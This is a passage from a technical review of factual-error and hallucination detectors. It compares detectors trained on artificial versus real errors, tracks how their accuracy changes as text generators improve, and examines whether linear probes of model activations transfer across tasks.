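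The table gives accuracy in per cent, balanced for the real summaries. "Artificial" means fresh errors from the same recipe as the training data.

| Training data | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, artificial | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, artificial | XSum, real |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FactCC operations | Whole summary | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| FactCC operations | DAE | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
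| FactCC operations | DAE-Weak | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | DAE | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

Every detector scored above 91% on artificial errors, but all scored much lower on real ones. The XSum test had only 500 summaries, which gives a standard error of at least 2.2 points, so none of the six XSum results is clearly better than guessing. Although a model produced the paraphrase errors, they were no better as training data than errors made by FactCC's rules, and they were worse on CNN/DailyMail.

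Even the 76.7% on CNN/DailyMail depended partly on human labels, because Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to choose among versions of each detector saved during training. Accuracy on artificial errors rose steadily during training, but accuracy on real summaries fluctuated, so a developer with only artificial test data could easily have picked a worse version.

They then trained the same detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had highlighted the unsupported words. On real XSum summaries, the whole-summary detector scored 65.6%, DAE-Weak 70.9% and DAE 78.7%. All three trained on the same errors, so familiarity with the error types can't explain the 13-point spread. Only DAE was trained on the highlights, while the other two were trained on one verdict per summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on these human labels scored 55.9%.

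### How much of the gap comes from error type?

Goyal and Durrett explain these results mainly by a mismatch between the artificial errors and the errors that models make. They classified the errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART, then a leading summariser, and in 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten models. 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic, whereas the CNN/DailyMail errors were mostly intrinsic. Many of the intrinsic ones came from shortening or fusing sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's operations rarely produce such errors.

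The samples are small and the categories somewhat subjective. On 50 summaries that both authors annotated, they agreed on what was an error 74% of the time and, where they marked the same words, on the category 84% of the time. The annotations are enough to show that XSum and CNN/DailyMail summaries go wrong in different ways, but not that this difference caused the detectors to fail.

One problem is that the counts and the accuracies come from different summaries. The 60% is for BART's summaries, but the XSum test set contains reference summaries and summaries by four other models. Goyal and Durrett also don't report recall by error type, so we can't tell whether the detectors missed extrinsic errors in particular.

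The artificial XSum data also labeled many extrinsic errors as correct. FactCC's operations were applied to reference summaries, and the unaltered references counted as correct, but Maynez and colleagues had found that about 75% of XSum's references contain content the article doesn't support. Training on these labels would teach a detector to accept extrinsic errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original FactCC was trained on sentences copied from the articles and still scored only 54.1% on XSum.

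Correct summaries also differ between the datasets. A correct XSum summary may compress several paragraphs into one sentence, unlike a copied or back-translated sentence. A detector trained without such summaries labelled "correct" may flag them, as the detector trained on word swaps flagged synonyms. False alarms lower balanced accuracy as much as missed errors do, and the published figures don't separate the two. The MNLI model's lead over FactCC on XSum fits this explanation, since the MNLI model was trained on freely worded correct claims but no summariser errors.

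The labelling rules differ too. An XSum summary counts as an error if annotators highlighted even one word in it. For CNN/DailyMail, Kryściński and colleagues judged each sentence as a whole and left out unreadable ones. Goyal and Durrett acknowledge that annotators for different datasets have different standards for what counts as an error, for example when a summary includes inferences or background knowledge, though they think current models rarely produce such cases.

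When the best detector trained on human labels moved from XSum to CNN/DailyMail, its balanced accuracy dropped by 22.8 points. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same, its recall must have dropped by twice that, about 46 points. Suppose that error type alone caused this drop, that 60% of the XSum errors were extrinsic, and that all the CNN/DailyMail errors were intrinsic. The detector would then have to catch extrinsic errors 76 points more often than intrinsic ones, for example 96% against 20%. If 80% of the XSum errors were extrinsic, the required difference would be 57 points. Either is possible, but both are large for a detector whose training data probably included plenty of intrinsic errors. It seems more likely that style, labelling or a badly placed threshold accounts for part of the drop.

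A change of summariser is a less likely cause, at least within XSum. For each of the four summarisers, Goyal and Durrett compared a DAE detector trained on summaries from every summariser with one trained only on summaries from the others. Leaving out the summariser being tested changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +2.7 points.

### Newer comparisons

These detectors are small by current standards, but the doubt about artificial errors persists. For machine translation, *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that artificial errors differ fundamentally from real ones, which include translations that repeat themselves or are unrelated to the original. Some developers now use both kinds of error. *PrefixNLI* (2025) trains on errors that models made naturally, for realism, and on errors that GPT-4 was instructed to write, for control over the types.

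In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) compared constructed errors with real ones in Japanese newspaper articles. They classified the mistakes in 234 published corrections from the Nikkei newspaper, then wrote programs to imitate seven common categories, including wrong names, dates, units and orders of magnitude. They also built 147 real test cases from the corrections, keeping only mistakes that could be fixed by replacing a word or number. GPT-5.4, prompted with six examples, had to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. Its F1 score was 52.0% on the constructed errors and 16.9% on the real ones. When it only had to pick out the sentence containing the error, its score was 43.8% on the constructed errors and 10.6% on the real ones.

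GPT-5.4 had no training for this task, so this large drop doesn't show that training on artificial errors fails. Iwamoto and colleagues also fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion parameters on roughly 69,000 constructed examples, which raised their word-level F1 from 10.9% to 36.2% and from 14.7% to 30.8%. But they tested the trained detectors only on constructed errors, not on the real corrections.

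The comparison does show that real errors can be much harder to detect than constructed ones of similar form, since the errors in both sets were wrong words or numbers. One likely reason is that the newspaper's editors had missed the mistakes it later corrected in print, whereas a program picks replacements without checking whether an editor would notice them. A detector could therefore do badly on real errors even if it had seen all their types before. The newspaper's mistakes were also made by people, and Iwamoto and colleagues found almost no wrong units, wrong orders of magnitude or wrongly chosen Japanese characters among 620 answers from two benchmarks of model hallucinations.

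*HalluPeer* reports a better outcome on real errors. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than BERT, only on errors that a language model had planted in scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 authentic reviews in which annotators had found 20 mistakes. The detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. The true recall could be somewhat lower, because a detector that catches 90% of such mistakes would still find all 20 about one time in eight. These too were human mistakes, and the results aren't broken down by type, so they don't show whether any of the 20 was of a kind missing from the planted errors.

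False alarms are the more practical problem. If each of the 20 mistakes was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 250 reviews that had no mistake, and only about one flag in fourteen was right. On planted errors, 96% of the flags from a version of the same detector were right. Much of the difference is because real mistakes were so rare, but the false-alarm rate was also lower on the planted test, at about 4% based on the published precision, recall and accuracy. The clean reviews in the planted data were unusually tidy because the developers had kept only reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper. Some of the false alarms on authentic reviews came from reviewers quoting a paper's own exaggerated claims.

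## Do detectors keep working when the models they check improve?

A better generator makes fewer errors, and the most obvious ones tend to disappear first. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, even if none is of a new type. A detector's test scores can therefore become outdated without any change to the detector.

The main historical evidence comes from AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to study errors in summaries. It combines nine datasets in which people judged machine-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, and it groups the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest group comes from models that mostly predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group comes from early Transformers such as GPT-2. The newest comes from BART, PEGASUS and T5, but even these models date from about 2020.

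Tang and colleagues tested nine detectors, two of which had trained on labelled factual errors. One was DAE, which checks grammatical links, in a version trained on human-labelled XSum summaries. The other was SummaC-Conv, which has a small layer trained on FactCC's artificial errors. It extends SummaC-ZS, which applies an existing entailment model F to every pair of a summary sentence sᵢ and an article sentence xⱼ. For a summary of n sentences, SummaC-ZS computes

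score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ F(sᵢ, xⱼ)

so each summary sentence counts as well supported if at least one article sentence supports it. QAFactEval turns the summary into questions, answers them from the article and compares the answers. QuestEval does this too, and also checks the summary against questions drawn from the article. The other four detectors were ChatGPT prompts.

For each dataset and age group, the researchers chose every detector's threshold on validation data and then measured balanced accuracy on test data. The ChatGPT prompts with yes-or-no answers needed no threshold.

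| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, middle | XSum, newest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
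| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT, score of 0–100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

DAE has no scores for the older XSum summaries because its training data included them.

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest. Supervision can't be the only cause, because DAE and SummaC-Conv fell by 10.3 and 8.6 points, while QAFactEval fell by 18.7 and the ChatGPT prompts by 16 on average. On XSum, six of the eight detectors with complete results did better on the newest summaries than on the oldest.

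The age groups also draw on different mixes of the nine datasets, which had different annotators, so some of the fall could come from the change of annotators. SummEval and FRANK, two of the CNN/DailyMail datasets, allow a cleaner comparison because each covers both old and new generators. QAFactEval fell on both, from 81.4% to 65.2% on SummEval and from 77.3% to 54.7% on FRANK. DAE fell by 21 points on SummEval but by less than one on FRANK. SummaC-Conv rose slightly on SummEval and fell by 13 points on FRANK. The newest groups contain only 200 and 175 summaries, so some of this variation is probably noise, but the fall is less uniform than it appears in the pooled figures.

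How detectors rank also depends on how their thresholds are set. In a separate comparison, Tang and colleagues used one threshold per detector for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries. SummaC-Conv fell from best to worst of the five unprompted detectors, at 61.0%, while QAFactEval reached 67.8%.

### Did the types of error change?

Tang and colleagues attribute the CNN/DailyMail result to obvious mistakes, such as repetition, made by the oldest models. To see whether the types of error had changed in newer models, they applied their coarse categories to the four datasets with detailed annotations, and added a category for XSum summaries in which the whole sentence was wrong. The mix of types was fairly stable. Extrinsic errors made up about half of the errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries, decreasing slightly in newer models, and stayed at about 70% of those in XSum summaries.

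They also measured recall on summaries that contained only one type of error. The last column gives the range across the four ChatGPT prompts.

| Error type (number of summaries) | DAE | SummaC-Conv | SummaC-ZS | QAFactEval | QuestEval | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN/DM, intrinsic noun phrase (183) | 59.6 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 56.3 | 62.8 | 54.1–65.0 |
| CNN/DM, intrinsic predicate (60) | 53.3 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 45.0–73.3 |
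| CNN/DM, extrinsic noun phrase (220) | 67.7 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 72.3 | 61.8–71.8 |
| CNN/DM, extrinsic predicate (129) | 62.8 | 59.7 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 52.7–67.4 |
| XSum, intrinsic noun phrase (196) | – | 54.1 | 50.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 55.6–83.2 |
| XSum, intrinsic predicate (113) | – | 62.8 | 57.5 | 75.2 | 44.2 | 67.3–91.2 |
| XSum, intrinsic whole sentence (17) | – | 29.4 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 94.1 |
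| XSum, extrinsic noun phrase (434) | – | 64.5 | 48.6 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 53.7–77.2 |
| XSum, extrinsic predicate (181) | – | 60.8 | 47.5 | 70.2 | 50.3 | 65.7–89.5 |
| XSum, extrinsic whole sentence (197) | – | 70.6 | 36.0 | 79.2 | 69.0 | 67.5–93.9 |

A change in the broad mix of error types probably doesn't explain the fall. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval caught about 73% of extrinsic errors and 55% of intrinsic ones. If generators had switched completely from extrinsic to intrinsic errors, its recall would have dropped by 18 points, and its balanced accuracy by nine if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. Nine points is half the actual fall in balanced accuracy, and the annotations show a far smaller change in the mix than a complete switch. Errors probably became harder to detect within each category, or false alarms increased. The data can't separate these possibilities, because only about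 a tenth of the summaries in the recall analysis came from the newest generators.

Training a detector on an error category also didn't guarantee high recall. DAE was trained on both intrinsic and extrinsic errors, yet it missed between a third and a half of the errors in each category on CNN/DailyMail.

The same error category can be easy to detect in one dataset and hard in another. For the four unprompted detectors with results on both datasets, recall on extrinsic noun phrases was 12 to 33 points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. The researchers chose different thresholds for the two datasets, which may explain part of this gap. With the two yes-or-no ChatGPT prompts, recall was higher on XSum for every shared category. According to the paper's text, ChatGPT's recall was higher on CNN/DailyMail, but the paper's figures support this consistently only for the prompt that requests a score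 out of 100.

### Annotators disagree about types and about errors

Comparing results by error type assumes that datasets use the types in the same way, and they often don't. Summaries by the summariser BART are labelled with more intrinsic errors in one XSum dataset and more extrinsic noun-phrase errors in another. FRANK and XSumFaith, the dataset of Maynez and colleagues, cover the same XSum summaries but report very different mixes of error types. FRANK has an "out of article" category for extrinsic errors, but some of its "entity errors" are also extrinsic. Tang and colleagues left FRANK out of the recall analysis because its categories fitted theirs poorly.

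Datasets also disagree about whether a summary contains an error at all. While removing duplicates, the researchers found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, one as consistent with the article and the other as inconsistent. All but two of these conflicts were between FRANK and XSumFaith. The researchers resolved them by hand, but they could only find conflicts where datasets overlapped.

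Wrong labels lower a detector's measured score more as generators improve. Suppose annotators mislabel 3% of 1,000 sentences at random. If 300 sentences contain errors, the annotators will label about 312 as errors, of which 291 really are. A perfect detector flags only those 291 of the 312, so its measured recall is 93%. If a better generator makes only 60 errors, the annotators will label about 86 sentences as errors, but 28 of those sentences will be correct. The same detector's measured recall drops to 67%, and its balanced accuracy drops from 96% to 84%.

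### Generators of 2023 and 2024

In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists check summaries that five language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote of interviews and council meetings. Each summary focused on one topic, either central or marginal to the conversation. When a topic was barely mentioned, most of the models added outside information, so summaries of marginal topics contained more extrinsic errors.

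This changes the mix of errors but not the generators or source conversations, and it had a large effect on detectors. On single sentences from the interviews, QAFactEval's balanced accuracy was 74.0% for marginal topics and 53.9% for central ones. AlignScore, a detector trained on several tasks that compare two texts, scored 76.2% and 69.2%. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, had the same weakness, scoring 80.2% and 64.9%. The linguists' explanations also revealed error types that the older scheme doesn't separate, such as stating an opinion as fact or attaching a property to the wrong thing. For example, one summary said a current fleet was over budget, when the speaker meant its replacement. The detectors caught such errors less often than they caught extrinsic information.

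Newer text is not always harder to check, however. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets, most of them containing text by recent language models, and used a fixed threshold for each detector. DAE scored 50.8% on CNN/DailyMail summaries written by BART and other models of its time, but 69.5% on TofuEval's summaries of council meetings. The choice of dataset often mattered more than the choice of detector. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, all 18 detectors, including GPT-4, scored between 52% and 60%. The best of the paper's own detectors scored 59.0% there and 86.2% on another dataset.

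*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same detectors on summaries from successive periods. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries.

| Detector | AggreFact (BART, PEGASUS, T5) | RAGTruth (GPT-4, Llama-2 and others) | TofuEval meetings (GPT-3.5 and others) | FaithBench (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
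| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

AlignScore and TrueTeacher scored 15 to 20 points lower on the next two sets than on the BART-era summaries. MiniCheck dropped about one point, so a trained detector can keep working on text from newer generators. Some of AlignScore's drop was related to the form of the input. Its score on RAGTruth rose from 52.8% to 67.9% when another model first split the summaries into single claims, though splitting didn't help on TofuEval.

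*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries by ten language models and tested 12 detectors on them. All did badly, with none exceeding 58% balanced accuracy. But it deliberately used passages on which existing detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one is right, so on a test set made up entirely of such summaries their accuracies must average 50%, however good they are elsewhere. FaithBench used five detectors and a less strict selection rule, so accuracies on it need not average 50%, but the selection still pushes them in that direction. We therefore can't use the benchmark to judge how far detectors decline on ordinary text from these models.

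The FaithBench labels aren't arbitrary, though. Tamber and colleagues gave the reasoning model o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without these examples. The model may have learned the annotators' standards from them, or just which mistakes are common in summaries of that article.

### GPT-5 and later models

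*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriGray, the benchmark that covers the newest generators with human-labelled results of this kind. It adds summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to existing ones from FaithBench. Two annotators judged 2,044 sentences, and the table leaves out those they considered disputable. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

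| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ANAH-v2, trained | 11.7 | 5.1 | 53.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters, trained | 25.7 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| Lynx, 8 billion parameters, trained | 37.0 | 13.6 | 61.7 |
| Lynx, 70 billion parameters, trained | 38.7 | 6.5 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 21.3 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 71.0 | 6.0 | 82.5 |

The trained detectors missed most of the errors. A badly placed threshold may explain some of MiniCheck's low recall, but the larger Lynx model raised about as many false alarms as GPT-5 and caught only slightly more than half as many errors. On RAGTruth, however, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for a MiniCheck model of the same size.

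The difference should not be attributed entirely to newer generators. VeriGray's articles come from FaithBench, so they were also chosen to be hard for detectors. The scores also combine results from all the generators. GPT-5 made errors in about 6% of its sentences and Qwen3-8B in 32%, so weaker models contribute much of the recall figure, and it doesn't show how well MiniCheck detects GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage as a judge, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the annotators prompted a review of the labels.

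Outdated training data could still be part of the problem. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) argues that if the generator never changes, its errors follow fixed patterns, and the detector soon finds them easy and stops learning from them. Comparing GPT-5 with the trained detectors on VeriGray can't test this idea, because they differ in much more than the age of their training data.

Better generators also leave more sentences with no agreed answer on whether they are errors. For example, one summary states correctly that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times, but the article describes him as collecting six green jackets, the tournament's prize. Ding and colleagues put sentences that need such outside knowledge, along with ambiguous ones, in a "not sure" category. This category contained 16% of GPT-5's sentences, more than twice as many as had clear errors.

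A literature search in October 2026 found no human-labelled test of trained text detectors on a frontier model newer than GPT-5, though one may exist. Automatic labelling would be quicker but would introduce errors of its own. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compared seven language-model judges and several simpler methods with human labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Every judge and method agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other. Most judges agreed better with humans when prompted to decide whether an answer was true instead of whether the reference answer supported it.

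Meanwhile, companies use trained detectors to rate new models. Vectara, which makes HHEM, has used it to rank more than 130 language models by how often they hallucinate. The share of summaries such a detector flags is

pr + (1 − p)a

where p is the true share with errors, r is recall and a is the false-alarm rate. Suppose two models both make errors in 10% of their summaries, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it catches 80% of the older model's errors and 40% of the newer one's, it will flag 12.5% of the older model's summaries and 8.5% of the newer one's. The newer model will appear to hallucinate about a third less often, although both are wrong equally often.

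## Do probes of a model's internal states carry over to new tasks?

A probe classifies a language model's activations rather than text, and these activations might contain a signal for "false" that is the same in news summaries, medical answers and arithmetic. If so, a probe trained on a few kinds of error should also catch others. Most experiments on this idea test a probe on a new task or dataset, which rarely changes only the types of error.

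### How to fit a linear probe

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, follow the usual recipe. A model answers N questions, and a second model compares each answer with the known correct one. Answer i gets the label yᵢ = +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The hidden state hᵢ comes from one chosen layer and one chosen token, here the marker that ends the answer. Fitting the probe means finding the weights θ and the constant b that minimise

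(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The product yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b) is positive if the probe puts the answer on the correct side of its boundary, and its size grows with distance from the boundary. A product of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, a product of 0 adds 0.69, and a product of −2 adds 2.13, so confident mistakes have the most influence on θ. The last term penalises large weights, which helps because the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B, the main model in the paper, have 3,584 dimensions, and a probe with that many weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training set.

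Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The probe learns only a direction, θ, and a cut-off along it, set by b. AUROC depends only on the direction, because changing b shifts every score by the same amount. A low AUROC on a new task therefore means the direction doesn't separate right from wrong answers there, and moving the cut-off wouldn't help.

### The early claim of a general truth signal

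Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected true and false statements on several subjects and trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, on a model's hidden states. According to a review by Azizian and colleagues, classifiers trained on some of the subjects accurately predicted which statements on another subject were true. This suggested a signal that doesn't depend on the topic.

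In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) then repeated the experiment with small changes, such as negated sentences. Azizian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 20%. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, by Dubanowska and colleagues, describes accuracy after negation as random. Both papers treat the result as a serious failure. One possible explanation is that the network had learned to recognise sentences that are true and contain no negation. Without negated sentences in the training data, this rule and the correct one give the same answers, just as Rule A and Rule B did for the council report.

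Orgad and colleagues (2025) later tested probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. According to Azizian and colleagues' summary, probes trained on one dataset generally failed to work on the others.

Probes often score highly on a single dataset. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a small neural network used as a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of about 0.914 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On a synthetic benchmark, scores reached 1.000 at several layers. The best layer depended on the dataset. For Qwen, it was layer 19 on TruthfulQA, 25 on HaluEval's questions and 21 on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. A developer who picks a layer using one dataset may therefore lose some accuracy on another, in addition to any loss caused by the probe's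 direction.

### Seven datasets and their directions

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. NQ and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, as do TriviaQA and SQuAD, which also provide a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic and word problems. Probes carried over among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but not to or from biology and mathematics, and AUROC fell substantially for most pairs of training and test datasets. Results were similar for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini.

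To find the reason, the researchers compared the directions of the probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two probes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes had one above 0.7. The researchers also fitted probes that could use only a few of the 3,584 dimensions. Most pairs of these shared less than 15% of their dimensions, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%.

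A simplified case shows how much the angle might matter. Suppose that correct and wrong answers on the new task form two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance Σ, and that δ is the difference between their centres. A probe with direction θ then has

AUROC = Φ(θ·δ / √(2θᵀΣθ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the clouds are equally wide in every direction and their centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart, a probe pointing along δ scores 0.86. One with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to δ scores 0.70, and one with a similarity of 0.12 scores 0.55. By this measure a similarity of 0.5 is a partial success, although the paper's title calls the directions orthogonal.

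Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the cosine similarity between two probes is only a rough guide to how similarly they rank answers. Two probes at right angles can still rank answers similarly if both detect the same widely varying feature. Across the pairs of datasets, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost. Azizian and colleagues say the geometry causes the drop, but the correlation doesn't establish that.

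Training on several tasks at once didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The researchers then fitted a probe to the seventh dataset using only combinations of the directions learned from the other six. It also did worse than the unrestricted probe, so part of the direction it needed was missing from the other six. A more complex detector, with 16 small networks and a gate that chose between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

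More encouragingly, a single probe trained on all seven datasets in the same experiments scored only slightly below the seven separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding up the separate probes' weights. If the separate probes' directions had opposed each other, adding them would have cancelled much of the signal. One direction worked fairly well on all seven tasks once the training data included all of them, although the paper concludes that the different "geometries of truth" are irreconcilable. The difficulty is finding the right direction for a task with no labelled answers.

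Even on such tasks, the probes did somewhat better than chance. Azizian and colleagues measured how many wrong answers a probe trained on the other six datasets would accept as correct. At the default cut-off, it accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones on average, a balanced accuracy of 59%. They also tried conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a cut-off that keeps an error rate under a chosen limit, here 30%. The standard version accepted 25% of wrong answers and 56% of correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 65.5%. But its guarantee depends on new data resembling the held-out examples, and in the worst fifth of cases it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. A stricter version for multiple tasks kept that figure to 23%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers.

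### How much one direction explains

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what a probe's direction consists of. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the correct and incorrect responses supplied with each prompt in TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. The models wrote no responses of their own. The mean shift is the vector from the average hidden state of correct responses to the average hidden state of incorrect ones. Scoring each response by its position along this vector gave an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over models and datasets, while a well-regularised probe with free weights reached 0.952.

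The mean shift therefore accounts for about three quarters of the probe's lead over chance. Much of the rest seems to come from using the other dimensions to cancel noise along the mean shift. A classical method that does this by estimating the covariance Σ scored 0.920.

Lee and colleagues also removed the mean shift from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499. They take this as direct evidence that the signal depends on the mean shift, but a linear probe would score about 0.5 after this change even if correct and incorrect responses still differed in some other way, such as how widely their hidden states spread. Once the mean shift is gone, the two classes have the same average in the training data, and the logistic loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. The mean shift's score of 0.834 on its own is better evidence that the signal depends on it.

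The mean shifts of different datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, well above the 0.013 expected of random directions but low enough to predict poor transfer. With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, probes on Mistral-7B reached an average of 0.703, against 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset. They had therefore regained less than half of the advantage over chance, though the researchers describe the recovery as rapid.

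To explain the low similarity, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question. They found a similarity of 0.85 between the halves' mean shifts, and infer that each dataset contains its own types of hallucination, each with its own direction. This would be important for unseen error types, but the split can't establish it, because both halves have the same format and the same way of producing wrong answers. If each dataset's direction came from these incidental features, the halves would also agree with each other and differ from the dialogues. The result does show that a change of topic within a benchmark matters little, as Azaria and Mitchell had found.

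A small pilot by Lee and colleagues changed the source of the errors but kept the same benchmark, TruthfulQA. On the benchmark's ready-made answers, a full probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.943. The mean shift from those answers scored 0.477 when applied to 817 answers the model had written itself, and its cosine similarity with the mean shift of the model's own answers was −0.095. The size of the drop is uncertain because the pilot compared a full probe with a single direction, on one model and one dataset. The result still casts doubt on high scores from ready-made errors, as the tests on real summaries did for detectors trained on artificial errors. When a model processes a ready-made error, its hidden state may differ because it would never have written that sentence, and that clue is missing when the model makes the mistake itself.

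### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska and colleagues found that a detector can also score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task instead of detecting errors. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2 7B made errors in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The researchers' rule, which flags every business description and nothing else, scored an AUROC of 0.712 on the test set. ReDeEP, then a leading method, measures how much a model copies from its source and how much its later layers alter the prediction. Its main version scored 0.733. SAPLMA scored 0.704, slightly less than the rule.

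A rule that flags every description and no answers or summaries would get an AUROC of 0.71, even though it can't tell one description from another. In the test set, about 82% of the descriptions contained errors, compared with about 34% of the answers and summaries. If the three tasks are equally common, the rule catches 54% of all errors and flags 12% of correct responses. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, which here is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

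A detector that works on activations could easily learn this shortcut. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a linear probe on the last layer identified them perfectly. It is harder to prove that ReDeEP relies on the shortcut, but its scores within each task suggest that it gains a lot from differences between tasks. It scored 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on descriptions, the last of which is worse than guessing. A plain logistic-regression probe scored 0.690, 0.638 and 0.656 on the same three tasks, and 0.795 when they were pooled.

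The probes were only modestly better than chance on their original task, so their performance had little room to fall on new ones. Dubanowska and colleagues next tested detectors on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. The table gives the detectors' AUROC figures for Llama-2 7B. One detector uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

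| Detector | Trained or tested directly on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The first three detectors fell nearly to chance. ReDeEP was no better than chance to begin with, so its result is not evidence about transfer. But on another dataset, Dolly, its score with Llama-3 8B fell from 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly to 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The probes also scored near 0.5 when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. Even logistic regression trained only on RAGTruth's question answering, the task most like SQuAD, scored just 0.509 on SQuAD.

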